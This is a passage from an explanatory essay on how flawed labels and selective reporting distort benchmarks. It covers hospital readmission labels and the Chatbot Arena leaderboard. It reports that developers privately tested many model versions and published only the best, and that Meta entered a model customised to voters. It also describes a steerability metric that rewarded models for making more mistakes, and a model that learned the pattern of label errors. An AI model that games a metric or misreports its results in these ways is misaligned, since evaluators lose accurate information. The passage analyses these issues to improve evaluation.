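| Patients flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Inpatient returns found | 102 of 170 | 110 of 170 |
| Observation returns found | 18 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Share found, Medicare's definition | 60% | 65% |
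| Share found, all returns to a bed | 60% | 56.5% |

Model Y has learned not to flag the patients whom hospitals tend to place under observation. If the group published only the first score, developers would choose Y, even though X finds more of the people who need a bed. Adding the second score takes little extra computing, but the group would no longer have a single ranking. It should tell users that Medicare's definition is suited to forecasting the penalty and the broader one to making decisions about care.

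Both scores still rely on claims, so the group asks reviewers not employed by the hospitals to find out what happened to a random sample of patients. Their reviews can reveal returns that no hospital billed for. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, describes relabelling by clinicians as workable for some outcomes but labour-intensive. If each review takes an hour, 500 reviews would occupy one person for about three months. Reviewers have to contact patients before the group removes names from the records, so outside researchers cannot add this check to MIMIC later.

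An AI model can check records much more cheaply. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels*, Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan used a language model to look for evidence of each billing code in 10,000 discharge notes and remove the codes it could not support. But a code without support in the note may still be correct, because the hospital's coders saw other documents. The model also cannot find a return that is missing from the records. Unlike the team that audited MedCalc-Bench, the researchers had not yet checked a sample of the model's judgements by hand.

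Finally, the group sets a date to repeat the review, perhaps in two years, or sooner if a major rule changes. Without a date, developers may keep using a benchmark long after recording practices have changed. *Beyond ICD Codes* still used MIMIC-III in 2026. Each repeat costs about as much as the first review, and scores from different versions are hard to compare unless the group runs some of the same models on both. If nobody will pay for another review, the group can at least publish an expiry date for the benchmark.

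### When AI developers are the ones being scored

AI developers have a stake in their own benchmark results, even when someone else produces the labels. On Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and is now called Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

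*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests between 243 models from 42 developers. Several of its researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The study found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

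To show how this could raise a score, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. They do, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck.

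In their simulations, Singh and colleagues found a benefit of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which it said the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

LMArena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would look about 13 points better than it is. But developers normally test versions that differ. Two versions of a larger model entered by Singh's team scored 1,059 and 1,097. If part of that gap is real, that part will persist in new votes. LMArena thinks testing several versions helps developers find their best model, while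 Singh and colleagues worry that developers will choose models that suit Arena's voters and are no better elsewhere.

Llama 4 gave reason for concern because the version Meta entered on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an operator's statement quoted by Willison (2025). The operator said that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator also added the public version to the site and tightened the site's rules.

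Developers also receive users' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how many points the data would add on the Arena itself.

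The site has since changed several rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had dropped without notice. But Arena's updated policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result and limit the number of versions. New votes remove the advantage of a lucky score in private testing, but developers can still pick the version that voters like best.

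Arena's changelog is a good example of the dated log that a readmission benchmark needs. In September 2026, Arena reported a flaw in its "steerability" score, which had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model therefore had more chances to score if it made more mistakes, and earned nothing for being right the first time. The new score covers every turn that the site can judge.

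A developer that publishes one version out of 27 is choosing what goes into its score. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar problem in health care. If a hospital's reward depends on the average outcome of the patients it treats, it gains by choosing patients who will do well anyway over those who would benefit most from treatment.

Unlike a hospital, which records its own readmissions, Arena gets its labels from voters who do not know which models they are judging and usually have nothing to gain from the result. Arena can also collect new votes at any time, whereas a hospital stay happens only once. But even honest votes measure which answer people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

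Another difference is that Arena earns income by selling evaluations to AI developers, whereas Medicare cuts payments to the hospitals it scores. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put annualised revenue at more than $100 million. The money comes from a service for AI labs and other businesses, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). This does not show that customers get better scores, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. But a benchmark's documentation should state who pays the operator, just as it should state what a hospital gained from its records.

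### Can a large, flawed test still rank models?

Independent reviews are expensive, so a benchmark will have few of them. Developers could reasonably argue that a large set of imperfect labels may be enough, since they mainly need to know which model is better.

When Abu Dayeh and colleagues removed unsupported codes from the MIMIC-IV labels, six coding models scored higher but ranked much as they had in an earlier study. However, the team trained and tested each model on the same set of labels, so the result does not show how models trained on the original codes would rank when tested against a more accurate set.

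Flawed labels preserve the ranking of models if the errors are unrelated to the models' predictions. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. A model that is correct for 85% of patients will match 78% of the labels, and one that is correct for 80% will match 74%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from five points to four, so the developer needs about one and a half times as many cases to detect it.

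The ranking can reverse if one model has learned the pattern of the errors, as model Y did. This also happened with the anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues tested. The X-ray audit also overturned its first ranking, in which models using only patient data beat those using only images by 0.737 to 0.283. After Bui and colleagues separated the patients and corrected the labels, the same patient data did no better than labelling everyone ill, while more detailed image data did better.

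For accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, a developer can calculate when one model's lead over another is too large to be explained by wrong labels. A wrong label affects the gap between two models only if they disagree about that patient. The model that was right then loses a point and the other gains one, which shifts the gap by two. Chance aside, a lead is therefore real if it is more than twice the share of wrong labels. In Sabbatini's data from the penalty period, about 2% of discharged patients returned only under observation and were labelled 0, so a lead of more than four percentage points would survive correcting those labels. This rule does not apply to the C statistic, which developers more often use for readmission.

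Even if every label is right, a large test that can separate strong models from weak ones often cannot separate models with similar scores. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used 28,659 test questions. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to rule out chance. One of the three remaining leads would lose its statistical support if the developer had privately tried three or more versions.

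Reviewers can help with these close comparisons by checking only patients on whom the two models disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 500 of 10,000 patients. Reviewers check a random 200 of the 500 and find that one model was right for 120 and the other for 80. That is enough to show which is more accurate, although the difference across all 10,000 patients is only about one percentage point. If reviewers sampled from all the patients instead, they would have to check about 4,000 to find 200 disagreements. Each new pair of models needs new reviews, so this works best for a final choice between two or three models that have already done well on the full set of records.
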